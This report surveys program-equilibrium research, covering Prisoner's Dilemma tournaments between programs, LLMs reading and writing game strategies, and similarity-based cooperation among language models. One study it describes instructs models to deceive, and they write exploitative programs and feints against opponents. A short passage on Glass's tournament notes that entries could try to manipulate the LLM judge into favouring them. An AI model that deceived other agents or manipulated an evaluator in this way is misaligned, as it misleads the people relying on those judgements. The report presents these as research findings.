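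Each player scored 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating therefore lowered a player's own score by 1 and raised the opponent's by 2, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1/2. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had met a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to finish.

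Each of the 21 programs played each of the others once. Every program would have scored 40 if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. The average was 29.4. Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reported that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random.

But each pair of programs had met only once. One reader ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, which changed the order:

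| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against the rest | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Ran the opponent's code, but almost always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran the opponent's code, with tricks aimed at other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
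| So8res | Ran the opponent's code, with tricks aimed at other simulators | 33 | 32.9 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |

The official winner, Margaret Sy's program, was lucky. It was written to defect 80% of the time, so it should have cooperated in about four of its 20 matches, but it cooperated in only one, which was worth three extra points. Glass cites the success of the random programs as evidence that attempts to analyse other programs had failed completely. The reruns support a weaker conclusion, because the two programs that did best in them used their opponents' code, though mostly to defect.

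The rules included a sample entry that cooperates with any opponent that would cooperate with a CooperateBot. Quinn expected other entrants to use similar tests and wrote a program to exploit them by cooperating only with CooperateBots. Its average score implies that about seven of the other 17 programs cooperated with it while it defected against them.

It also waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice would use up its ten seconds and score 0 instead of 1. The delay did not raise Quinn's own score, but lowering a rival's could help because the prize depended on rank. Players who cared only about the payoffs in the table would have no reason to add the delay.

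The entrant selbram expected to cooperate with many programs that simulated their opponent's move and copied it. Few such programs were entered, and selbram's program defected in every official match. Another entrant checked which programs had cooperated with it and concluded that a DefectBot, which nobody had entered, would have scored about the same.

### Why reading the code was difficult

Most of the programs that used the opponent's code ran it instead of analysing it, and random opponents made this unreliable. Suppose a program runs a coin-tosser once and copies the result. The coin-tosser tosses again in the real match, so the simulation doesn't predict its move. Against the coin-tosser, the copying program averages 1.5 points, while a DefectBot averages 2. A program could protect itself by running its opponent many times and defecting if the results varied. Several entrants said afterwards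 that they would have done this if they had expected so many random programs.

Searching an opponent's code for particular words worked badly. The program that came last, in both the official results and the reruns, cooperated if the code contained "quine", or if it contained neither "eval" nor "thread". It would therefore have cooperated with DefectBot.

Some programs did badly because of programming errors. One, related to PrudentBot, crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code. Other entrants had tried to outwit sophisticated opponents, but the field included three CooperateBots and four programs that played at random.

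The ranking also depended on those three CooperateBots. A program that always defects gets 9 points from them, and one that always cooperates gets 6. Without them, BloodyShrimp would have finished ahead of selbram, with an average of about 28 to selbram's 27 or so. Quinn would still have led with about 31.

### The 2014 tournament

A LessWrong user called tetronian2 ran a successor in Haskell the next year. Programs could run each other but could not see each other's code, so nobody could enter a CliqueBot. Matches now lasted 100 rounds instead of a single move, and players remembered the earlier rounds. In each round, players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector got 5.

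Eleven programs entered. All played each other, the low scorers dropped out, and the survivors played again. The organiser repeated this 1,000 times, so luck mattered much less than in 2013. In 963 runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot cooperated with each other to the end and tied for first. DefectBot never survived the opening stage, and neither did a program that defected at random one time in ten.

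The three winners used simulation to find out whether their opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. This helped with a weakness of tit for tat, which cannot punish a defection in the last round. A program that can run its opponent can punish such a defection in advance. CheeseBot's author gave a simple example:

```
program Foresight(opponent, history, round):
    if anyone has defected so far:
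        return D
    if round == 98 and the opponent, when simulated,
       defects in round 99 or 100:
        return D
    return C
```

An opponent does best against Foresight by cooperating in all 100 rounds, which earns 300 points. If it defects in round 98 or earlier, it gains 2 points and then loses at least 4, because Foresight defects for the rest of the match. If it would defect in round 99 or 100, Foresight defects from round 98 onwards. Two copies of Foresight do not simulate each other endlessly, because each simulates only later rounds, in which the other no longer runs simulations.

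This tournament produced far more cooperation than the one in 2013, but simulation may not have been the main reason. In a match of 100 rounds, players can punish a defection in later rounds. A version of tit for tat that used no simulation had the second-highest average score in the opening stage, though it never won. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well as DavidMonRoBot. The longest entry, at almost 500 lines, ran a series of simulations to sort its opponents into types, but it defected against its own copies and never got past the opening stage.

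### Language models as readers of code

Large language models can read a program without running it or searching for a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this on 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to get the correct answers.

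The names in a program can give its strategy away, so the researchers made two altered versions of each. In one they removed the comments and replaced the telling class names, and in the other they replaced all names with random strings. These are the scores of some of the better models and one small one. All except o4-mini had instructions to reason step by step, which o4-mini does anyway:

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
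|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they must have followed the logic of the code to some extent. Reasoning step by step mattered more and, for example, raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40% to 80%. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict, as they had been for the simulators in 2013.

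The question has only two answers, so a model that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time. The programs also come from a public library, so the models may have been trained on them or on descriptions of them. More basically, the test covers only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, so Quinn's program would count as cooperative even though it defected against all other opponents.

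### Language models as programmers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write programs to play for them, whereas in CoopEval the models chose each move themselves. Two copies of Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received the other's current code when it ran. The models then saw each other's programs and the results, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing of instructions. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as Hofstadter's prizes.

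The instructions came in three versions: to maximise payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and to use deception where it would help. The models also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

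The main results are payoffs rather than rates of cooperation. All three kinds of model generally scored highest against a model with cooperative instructions, which suggests some exploitation, though only a moderate amount. Models with deceptive instructions did not score much higher than their opponents. Models with purely payoff-maximising instructions were strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

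Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs from their code and their authors' plans. In its classification, the models with cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against their opponent's previous program and rarely tried to exploit it. Those with deceptive instructions made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints to any significant extent. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first attempt as unconnected to what the opponent had submitted before.

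The researchers traced whether the opponent's code affected any later step in a program, and found that it did so most in the first attempt and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models dropped the code-reading parts and settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves during the match. The models still read the opponent's last program before writing their next one, but the opponent may have changed its program by the time they play. A player who switches to a defecting program therefore goes unpunished until the next revision, unless the opponent's program can detect the change or retaliate during the match.

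Tit for tat also cannot punish a defection in the last round. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 each over ten rounds, but a player who switches to a program that defects only in round ten earns 32. A program that checked its opponent's code for a last-round defection could punish it in advance, as Foresight does.

To see which instructions would do best in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depended on the starting mix because there was more than one stable outcome, including a population of cooperative types and a population of deceptive ones.

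The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but its calculation compares only three sets of instructions, not all possible programs, and uses the average payoffs of one model's programs. It shows which of the three sets can displace the others, and adding a fourth could change the result.

### Strategies in ordinary language

In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, strategies are short documents in ordinary English rather than programs, and a language model acts as judge and applies them. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, only one player has a move. The dictator has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or takes them all.

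However, each strategy meets every other in both roles, and the two encounters together have the structure of a donation game. Glass measures the value of an amount v as ln(1 + v), so taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, and sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. By sharing, the dictator gives up 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43, a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 0.2.

The table shows the nine strategies with the number of times each shared and received a share, including once with its own copy. The last column applies the payoffs used here to the same decisions, so that each share costs 1 and gives the other player 3:

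| Strategy | Depends on | Shares with | Gave | Received | Glass's score | Score at 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Treatment of oneself | Those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.055 | 16 |
| Cooperation coalition | Treatment of others | Cooperators who are not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.005 | 18 |
| Chivalry | Treatment of others | Those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.651 | 16 |
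| Conditional cooperator | Treatment of oneself | Those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.298 | 14 |
| Anti-exploiter | Features of the text | Those who seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.621 | 13 |
| Universalizability | Features of the text | Those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.621 | 13 |
| Intelligence | Features of the text | Those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.864 | 11 |
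| Generous | Nothing | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.076 | 6 |
| Selfish | Nothing | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.432 | 3 |

The two strategies that ignore the other player's document came last. Selfish gave nothing away, but only Generous shared with it. The strategies that consider how a player treats others did well, but they differed in how they treated Generous. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous for supporting defectors, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. The two therefore took from each other, although both share with most cooperators. Standing rules must also determine how to judge someone who helps a bad player, but a community usually has one set of rules, whereas each document here contains its own.

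Mirror's narrow win depends on Glass's payoffs. Cooperation coalition shared five fewer times than Mirror, which raised its score by 3.38, and received one fewer share, which lowered it by 3.43. With the payoffs used here, Cooperation coalition wins by 2 points. It would also have won under Glass's payoffs if Chivalry had not entered, because Chivalry was the only strategy that shared with Mirror but not with Cooperation coalition.

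Even Selfish could outscore Mirror with a different set of opponents. With the payoffs used here, each additional copy of Generous gives Selfish 3 points and Mirror 2, so fourteen more copies would put Selfish ahead of Mirror. Selfish would still not pass Cooperation coalition, which also gains 3 points from each copy.

### How the results depend on the payoffs and the judge

Glass also varied how much players valued a share and let successful strategies become more common. Selfish comes to dominate if players value half the endowment at less than half as much as the whole, because two players who share are then worse off than two who take, but cooperation takes over if they value it at more than half. The cooperative result therefore depends on assuming that people value additional units less the more they have. If value were proportional to the amount, sharing would create no surplus.

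At the cost-to-benefit ratio of 1/3 used here, the population ends up divided equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. At Glass's own payoffs, about 80% of random starting populations end up the same way. The other 20% become a mixture of Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous. Almost everyone shares in both outcomes, but unconditional sharers survive only in the second, where Chivalry protects them.

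Claude Opus 4.6 judged the original tournament. Glass repeated the judging with two other models, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter is generous enough to defectors for Cooperation coalition to punish it. The agreement is good, but changing a single decision would change one player's score by at least 0.68, and only 0.05 separated first place from second, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order.

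The judge also had to decide what happens when two Mirrors meet, since they could both share or both take, like two programs that copy each other's move. It chose sharing. In its written reasoning on a similar case, it compared Mirror to tit for tat and called Mirror cooperative by nature. According to Glass, Mirror's author probably intended this, but a different judge could follow the same text and choose taking. Mirror succeeded partly because the judge preferred cooperation, whereas two FairBots cooperate because of what can be proved from their code.

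A document can also try to influence the judge instead of describing a strategy. The organiser reviews entries by hand and rejects obvious attempts. Without this review, players could gain by writing text that makes the judge share with them regardless of their own strategy.

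## Partial knowledge: similarity scores and blurred views of the program, 2022 to 2026

Most players know less about each other than the players in Glass's tournament, who could read each other's strategies in full. Two traders may know only that they bought their software from the same company, and Gauthier's translucent people could judge each other's dispositions only roughly. In 2022, researchers began to work out how much a program must learn about its opponent before cooperation becomes possible.

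### A single number

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, replace the opponent's source code with one number, which measures how different the two programs are. Their main example covers the game used here, with 1 added to every payoff. Each player chooses a limit and submits this program:

```
program Threshold(difference):
    if difference <= limit:
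        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The difference is the gap between the two limits plus a random error between 0 and 1, which each program receives separately. If the limits are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The program with the limit of 0.5 then cooperates only if its error is at most 0.25, which happens 25% of the time. The other program cooperates 50% of the time.

Suppose both players choose a limit of 1. The gap is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. The table shows what happens if one player lowers the limit and the other keeps it at 1:

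| Lower limit | Player with the lower limit cooperates | Other player cooperates | Payoff of the player with the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering the limit by 0.1 makes the program both stricter and more different from its opponent, so it cooperates 20 percentage points less often. The program gains 0.2 from this but loses 0.3 because the opponent cooperates 10 points less often. Raising the limit above 1 doesn't help either, because the program already always cooperates and would only look more different. So both programs having a limit of 1 is an equilibrium. The same calculation works in any donation game in which the benefit is at least twice the cost.

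This policy copes with small mismatches better than CliqueBot, which defects if the two programs differ by a single space. When a player with a limit of 1 meets one with a limit of 0.9, the first averages 1.5 and the second 1.9. But the policy can be exploited when the mismatch is large. The player with a limit of 1 averages −0.5 against one with a limit of 0.5.

The players still have to agree on a limit. If both choose 0.4, both cooperate 40% of the time, and neither gains by changing alone. The same is true of any shared limit between 0 and 1. If both choose 0 or less, both always defect, and this is an equilibrium too.

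The random error helps to deter players from exploiting each other. Without it, a player could choose a limit of 0.4 against a limit of 1. The difference would always be 0.6, so the player with the limit of 0.4 would defect, the other would cooperate, and the defector would get 3. With the error, the opponent's cooperation falls gradually as the gap grows, so even a small change makes the opponent less likely to cooperate. The size of the error doesn't matter, because players can scale their limits to match it. But if the error has no upper bound, full cooperation is impossible, because only a program that ignores the number could cooperate every time, and the opponent would exploit such a CooperateBot.

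### What one number can support

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure can simply be 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. Each program then plays its agreed part at 0 and punishes at 1. This is the same comparison of texts that CliqueBot makes, except that the measure does it instead of the programs.

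Such a measure can support very unequal deals, as Tennenholtz's programs can. More natural measures rule these out in the donation game. Suppose the measure treats the two players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and lets a program look as different as possible while making any move. Then both players get the same payoff in an equilibrium if no other equilibrium is better for one of them and at least as good for the other. If their payoffs were unequal, the player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's program.

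### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

To test whether learning programs would discover these equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks. Cooperating meant reproducing one complicated mathematical function, and defecting meant reproducing another, so a network could not cooperate by accident. Anything in between counted as partial cooperation. Cooperating gave the other network five times what the cooperator gave up. Each network received a noisy number based on how differently the two networks responded to a sample of inputs. The networks took turns learning, each improving its payoff against the other's current version.

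Starting from random settings, the networks generally learned to defect. Mutual defection gave each player −5 and mutual cooperation −1, and the average payoff over 26 runs was about −5.3. This is expected, because cooperating with similar opponents helps a network only if its opponent does the same. Defecting is always better against an opponent that ignores the similarity score, so neither network gains by being the first to cooperate.

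The researchers then had each network practise against copies of itself and randomly generated networks before it met its opponent. In practice, the networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. When they were paired, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players in a pair earned almost the same amount.

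The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, then cooperated less as they trained against each other. The preparation also taught them to tell copies from random networks, which is easier than telling a cooperator from an opponent that has learned to defect. So the experiments show that learning programs can keep some of this kind of cooperation once they have it, but not that they would learn it without help.

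### Telling language models how similar they are

In the threshold model, the similarity score depends on which program a player submits, so a player who switches to a stricter program looks less similar to the opponent and loses some of the opponent's cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied a score that is already fixed when players choose. They told language models that the other player's way of making decisions was a given percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100%, and that the other player had the same information. The researchers made up the scores and instructed the models to maximise their own points.

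Defecting now does not change what the opponent sees, so a causal decision theorist would defect at every similarity score, even 100%. The score matters to a player who treats their own choice as evidence about the other player's, as in Hofstadter's superrationality.

The game was the one from CoopEval, in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. Without any mention of similarity, the results were also much the same: every model except GPT-4o practically always defected. With a score, the models differed widely:

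| Model | Response to the score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Changed abruptly from defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Changed gradually from defection to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Changed from defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its moves at every score, cooperating slightly more at high ones |
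| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |

The six models in the first three rows always defected at a similarity score of 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Each figure comes from only ten answers, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference between always defecting and always cooperating is clear.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Another language model sorted the reasons they gave and found that maximising one's own payoff was important at all similarity scores, arguments in the style of superrationality became more common as the score rose, and concern for the combined payoff was rare. GPT-5.4 mini instead concluded from the similarity that both players will defect, since they reason alike and defection is dominant. This is the standard reply to Rapoport, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave it when the score was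 100%.

### What a similarity of 60% means

Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium based on the more cooperative reasoning. Both players start with the same strategy. A player considering a change assumes that the other would make the same change with probability s and would otherwise keep the original strategy. The strategy is an equilibrium if, on that assumption, neither player expects to gain from any change.

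With the payoffs used here, suppose that both players cooperate. A player who thinks about defecting expects the other to defect as well with chance s, which gives 0, and to go on cooperating with chance 1 − s, which gives 3. Defecting is therefore worth 3(1 − s) on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Mutual cooperation holds when

```
3(1 − s) ≤ 2,   that is,   s ≥ 1/3
```

Now suppose both defect. A player who considers cooperating expects 2 with chance s and −1 otherwise, which averages 3s − 1. This is no better than the 0 from mutual defection if s is at most 1/3. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium when s is below 1/3, and mutual cooperation is the only one when s is above it. Most definitions of equilibrium in program games allow both outcomes, so this one gives a sharper prediction.

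The threshold is again the cost-to-benefit ratio. In both calculations, cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by s, which is the difference x − y from the argument about symmetry. When s is 0, the definition is the same as Nash equilibrium, and when s is 1, the players choose the best outcome in which both do the same, as Rapoport recommended.

In the models' game, the threshold is 50%. Some models reasoned this way and worked out that figure themselves. Others instead took the score to mean the chance that the two moves match. At a score of 80%, one answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cooperating at 1.6 points and defecting at 1.4. The 1.4 comes from an 80% chance of mutual defection, worth 1, and a 20% chance of exploiting a cooperator, worth 3. On this reading, cooperating is better only above 75%. The scores tested were ten percentage points apart, so a switch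 to cooperating at 60% fits the 50% threshold, and a switch at 80% fits the 75% threshold.

The models also responded to changes in the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, the threshold fell to 1/5 or 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the threshold unchanged, made no real difference. Gemini's switch to cooperation became sharper when it had more room to reason.

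Other changes affected cooperation even though they should not have. When the score was worded as a difference, so that 70% similar became 30% different, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude never cooperated. The models also cooperated less in a three-player game where each could pay into a shared pot, although the theoretical threshold was again 1/2. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards.

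### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict the other player's move. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Some scores came from tests of expert knowledge, moral judgement, personality or career interests, and one came from decisions in the same kind of game. Two others were the share of matching results after an outside process tossed a coin or rolled a die many times for each model.

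The source of the scores made little difference, although the models were told to think hard about its relevance. Gemini and Claude cooperated more when the random scores were high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The researchers compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

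Matching coin tosses give even an evidential decision theorist no reason to cooperate, because they do not make the opponent any more likely to copy one's choice. The difference x − y is therefore the same at a score of 100% as at 0%. The models that cooperated seem to have responded more to the word "similar" than to any evidence behind it.

The researchers also measured the real similarity of the five models on four tests and let them play with those scores. The results depended heavily on the test:

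| Test behind the score | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Moral choices | 73% |
| Personality | 71% |
| Problems like Newcomb's | 43% |
| Expert knowledge | 2% |

Of the four tests, the questions about Newcomb's problem are the most relevant, since some ask directly whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. Yet they produced less cooperation than a personality test. When the models judged their similarity to the other player from its answers and explanations, they achieved between 55% and 73% of the possible gain with each of the four tests. This includes the test of expert knowledge, on which the models' answers mostly differed, so they clearly overestimated how alike they were.

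In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the scores described here did worse than CoopEval's repetition, mediators and contracts. Kundu and colleagues rank the best of these scores above mediators and below contracts, but that comparison appears to use CoopEval's averages over four games.

### A probability for each possible opponent

A similarity score compares a player with its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues use a more general kind of partial knowledge, in which a program receives a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted, from a list both players know. The input might be an 80% chance of DUPOC and a 20% chance of DefectBot.

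Partial transparency covers everything between no knowledge and full source access. The player receives an input that depends on the opponent's actual program but does not necessarily identify it.

A program like DUPOC, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will, now needs a rule for acting on probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues give every program the same kind of rule:

```
program Cautious(probabilities):
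    total = 0
    for each program P on the list:
        if the original program would cooperate with P:
            total = total + probability of P
    if total >= caution:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

With the input above, the cautious version of DUPOC cooperates if its caution is 0.8 or less, because it would cooperate with another DUPOC but not with DefectBot. If the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, the cautious version gets −1. So it is exploitable even though every proof it finds is correct, because the proofs are only about programs that the opponent might be.

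### Changes that the opponent cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that partly answers the question of how much players need to see. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every input that program might receive and every possible move, the list contains a program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move on that input. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each submits a single program lead only to outcomes that are already equilibria of the base game.

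The proof is short. Suppose that programs A and B are in equilibrium and make the moves a and b.

1. Let x be the best response to b in the base game. By assumption, there is a program A′ that looks the same as A to the opponent and plays x on the input that A receives.
2. Suppose that the first player submits A′ instead of A. B receives the same input as before, so it still plays b.
3. A′ receives the same input as A did, because that input depends only on B. So A′ plays x, and the outcome is (x, b).
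4. A and B are in equilibrium, so this change cannot raise the first player's payoff. But no move does better against b than x, so a must do equally well. It is therefore a best response to b.
5. The same argument for the second player shows that b is a best response to a, so (a, b) is an equilibrium of the base game.

If even one player's deviations are undetectable, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By steps 1 to 4, that player defects in every equilibrium. The other player would get −1 by cooperating and can secure 0 by submitting DefectBot, so they defect too. Mutual cooperation therefore requires each player to see something about the other that changes when the other's move changes.

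What players learn matters more than how much they learn. Knowing every line of the opponent's program except the last is worthless if the last line could still reverse the move. But one bit is enough if it shows whether the opponent is running the agreed program, as in the folk theorem for similarity measures.

The threshold programs support cooperation because a player cannot defect more often without changing the limit, which changes the difference that the opponent sees. A personality test score has no such connection to the game. If a player can make a model defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing its test answers, the score stays the same, so it cannot support a cooperative equilibrium between players who reason causally. The models in the experiment cooperated anyway, but anyone who sent a defecting model with the same test results would have gained.

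The theorem gives a condition under which partial knowledge is useless. It does not show that partial knowledge is useful whenever the condition fails, so Duclaux and colleagues turned to examples.

### Eight programs in full view

Their main experiment uses the payoffs of this report's table and a list of eight programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
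| DUPOC | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CUPOD | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |

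Despite its name, TitForTatBot has no earlier rounds to look back on. It runs the opponent's program against CooperateBot and copies the result.

With full source access, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria, including those in which players choose among programs at random. In the first, everybody defects, using DefectBot or a mixture of DefectBot and OBot. The second is a single equilibrium in which both players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, cooperate with each other 61% of the time and earn an average of 1.5. In the third, everybody cooperates, using DUPOC alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

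DUPOC is the only program that full cooperation requires. Let c be the probability of CooperateBot and t the probability of TitForTatBot. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot but gets nothing from the other two, so it averages 3c. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, exploits TitForTatBot and gets nothing from DUPOC, so it averages 2c + 3t. If either average were above 2, a player would switch to that program. The limit on 3c means that c is at most 2/3. Adding the limit on 2c + 3t means that c + t is at most 8/9, reached when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9, so DUPOC must have a probability of at least 1/9.

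The researchers simulated 1,000 populations to see which equilibrium they would reach. Each began with a random mixture of programs, and programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of the populations, and DUPOC was the only survivor in eight.

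### Eight programs in a blurred view

Duclaux and colleagues then blurred the programs' view of each other. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which program its opponent is, with the highest for the actual program and lower ones for programs that differ from it more. They measured the difference between two programs in two ways. The behavioural measure is how many of the eight programs the two would treat differently. The code measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, divided by the length of the longer one.

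For example, suppose each additional difference in behaviour halves the probability. If the opponent is DUPOC, the input is 50% DUPOC, 12.5% each for TitForTatBot, CUPOD and OBot, and smaller amounts for the rest. DUPOC would cooperate with itself, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together have a probability of 64%. If the opponent is DefectBot, their combined probability is only about 9%, because the program most like DefectBot is OBot, and DUPOC defects against both. With a caution of 0.6, two DUPOCs therefore cooperate with each other and still defect against DefectBot, but with a caution of 0.7 they defect against each other too.

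To compare the two measures, the researchers define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the view removes on average. It runs from 0, where all eight programs remain equally likely, to 1, where the view identifies the opponent. In the example, it is about 0.35.

They increased transparency in steps of 0.01 and recorded when an equilibrium with full cooperation first appeared:

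| Caution | Transparency needed, behaviour | Transparency needed, code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 0.5, players need a view of the opponent's behaviour with a transparency of only 0.14, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely programs. At a caution of 0.8, they need a transparency of 0.48, which is like choosing among three. Information about code works better than information about behaviour when the programs are not very cautious, and worse when they are very cautious.

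In the last row, DUPOC cooperates only once the blur is gone. Any blur leaves every program on the list, including DefectBot, with some probability, so DUPOC's total stays below 1. A view that ruled out some programs completely could allow cooperation at a caution of 1 without identifying the opponent.

The simulated populations changed at the same points. At a caution of 0.8, for instance, every equilibrium was mutual defection when behavioural transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium and every population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low behavioural transparency, where they kept cycling among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters.

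### Other lists and unproved cases

These thresholds come from one list of eight programs. The researchers also tried lists of seven, ten and twelve programs, but only with full source access. The same three levels of cooperation appeared each time. All the populations reached full cooperation with the lists of seven and twelve, and 97.5% did with the list of ten.

The ten-program list adds two programs that each cooperate with every opponent except one. One of them defects only against DUPOC, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and DUPOC scores 0. In some populations DUPOC became so rare that defection persisted. The twelve-program list also includes CIMCIC, which makes the same moves as DUPOC against the original eight programs. The program that defects against DUPOC cooperates with CIMCIC because it is a different program. Full cooperation then returned in every population.

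A harder test would add programs that look like DUPOC but defect, such as the altered copy from the argument over symmetry. That copy differs from DUPOC by one line, so the code measure would show almost no difference between them. A blurred view of DUPOC would then give the copy nearly as much probability as DUPOC, and above a caution of about 0.5, two DUPOCs would not cooperate until their view was sharp enough to tell DUPOC from the copy. The thresholds in the table are low partly because no program on the list was written to look like a cooperator and defect.

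The results also depend on the unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which affects two match-ups, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot. For the results above, Duclaux and colleagues assume that DUPOC cannot find the proof it needs within its limit and so defects against both. If it can find the proof, both pairs cooperate. This changes little with full source access. Of the 1,000 populations, 959 still reach full cooperation and the other 41 remain stuck in defection.

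The level of caution matters more when players have only a blurred view of each other's programs. Full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, and populations still reach it. At the higher levels of caution, it is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, but not in the gaps between them. Increasing transparency from one of these ranges into a gap therefore removes the cooperative equilibrium. More information can reveal a defector, but it also changes the input that every program receives, so it may change what the cooperators do.
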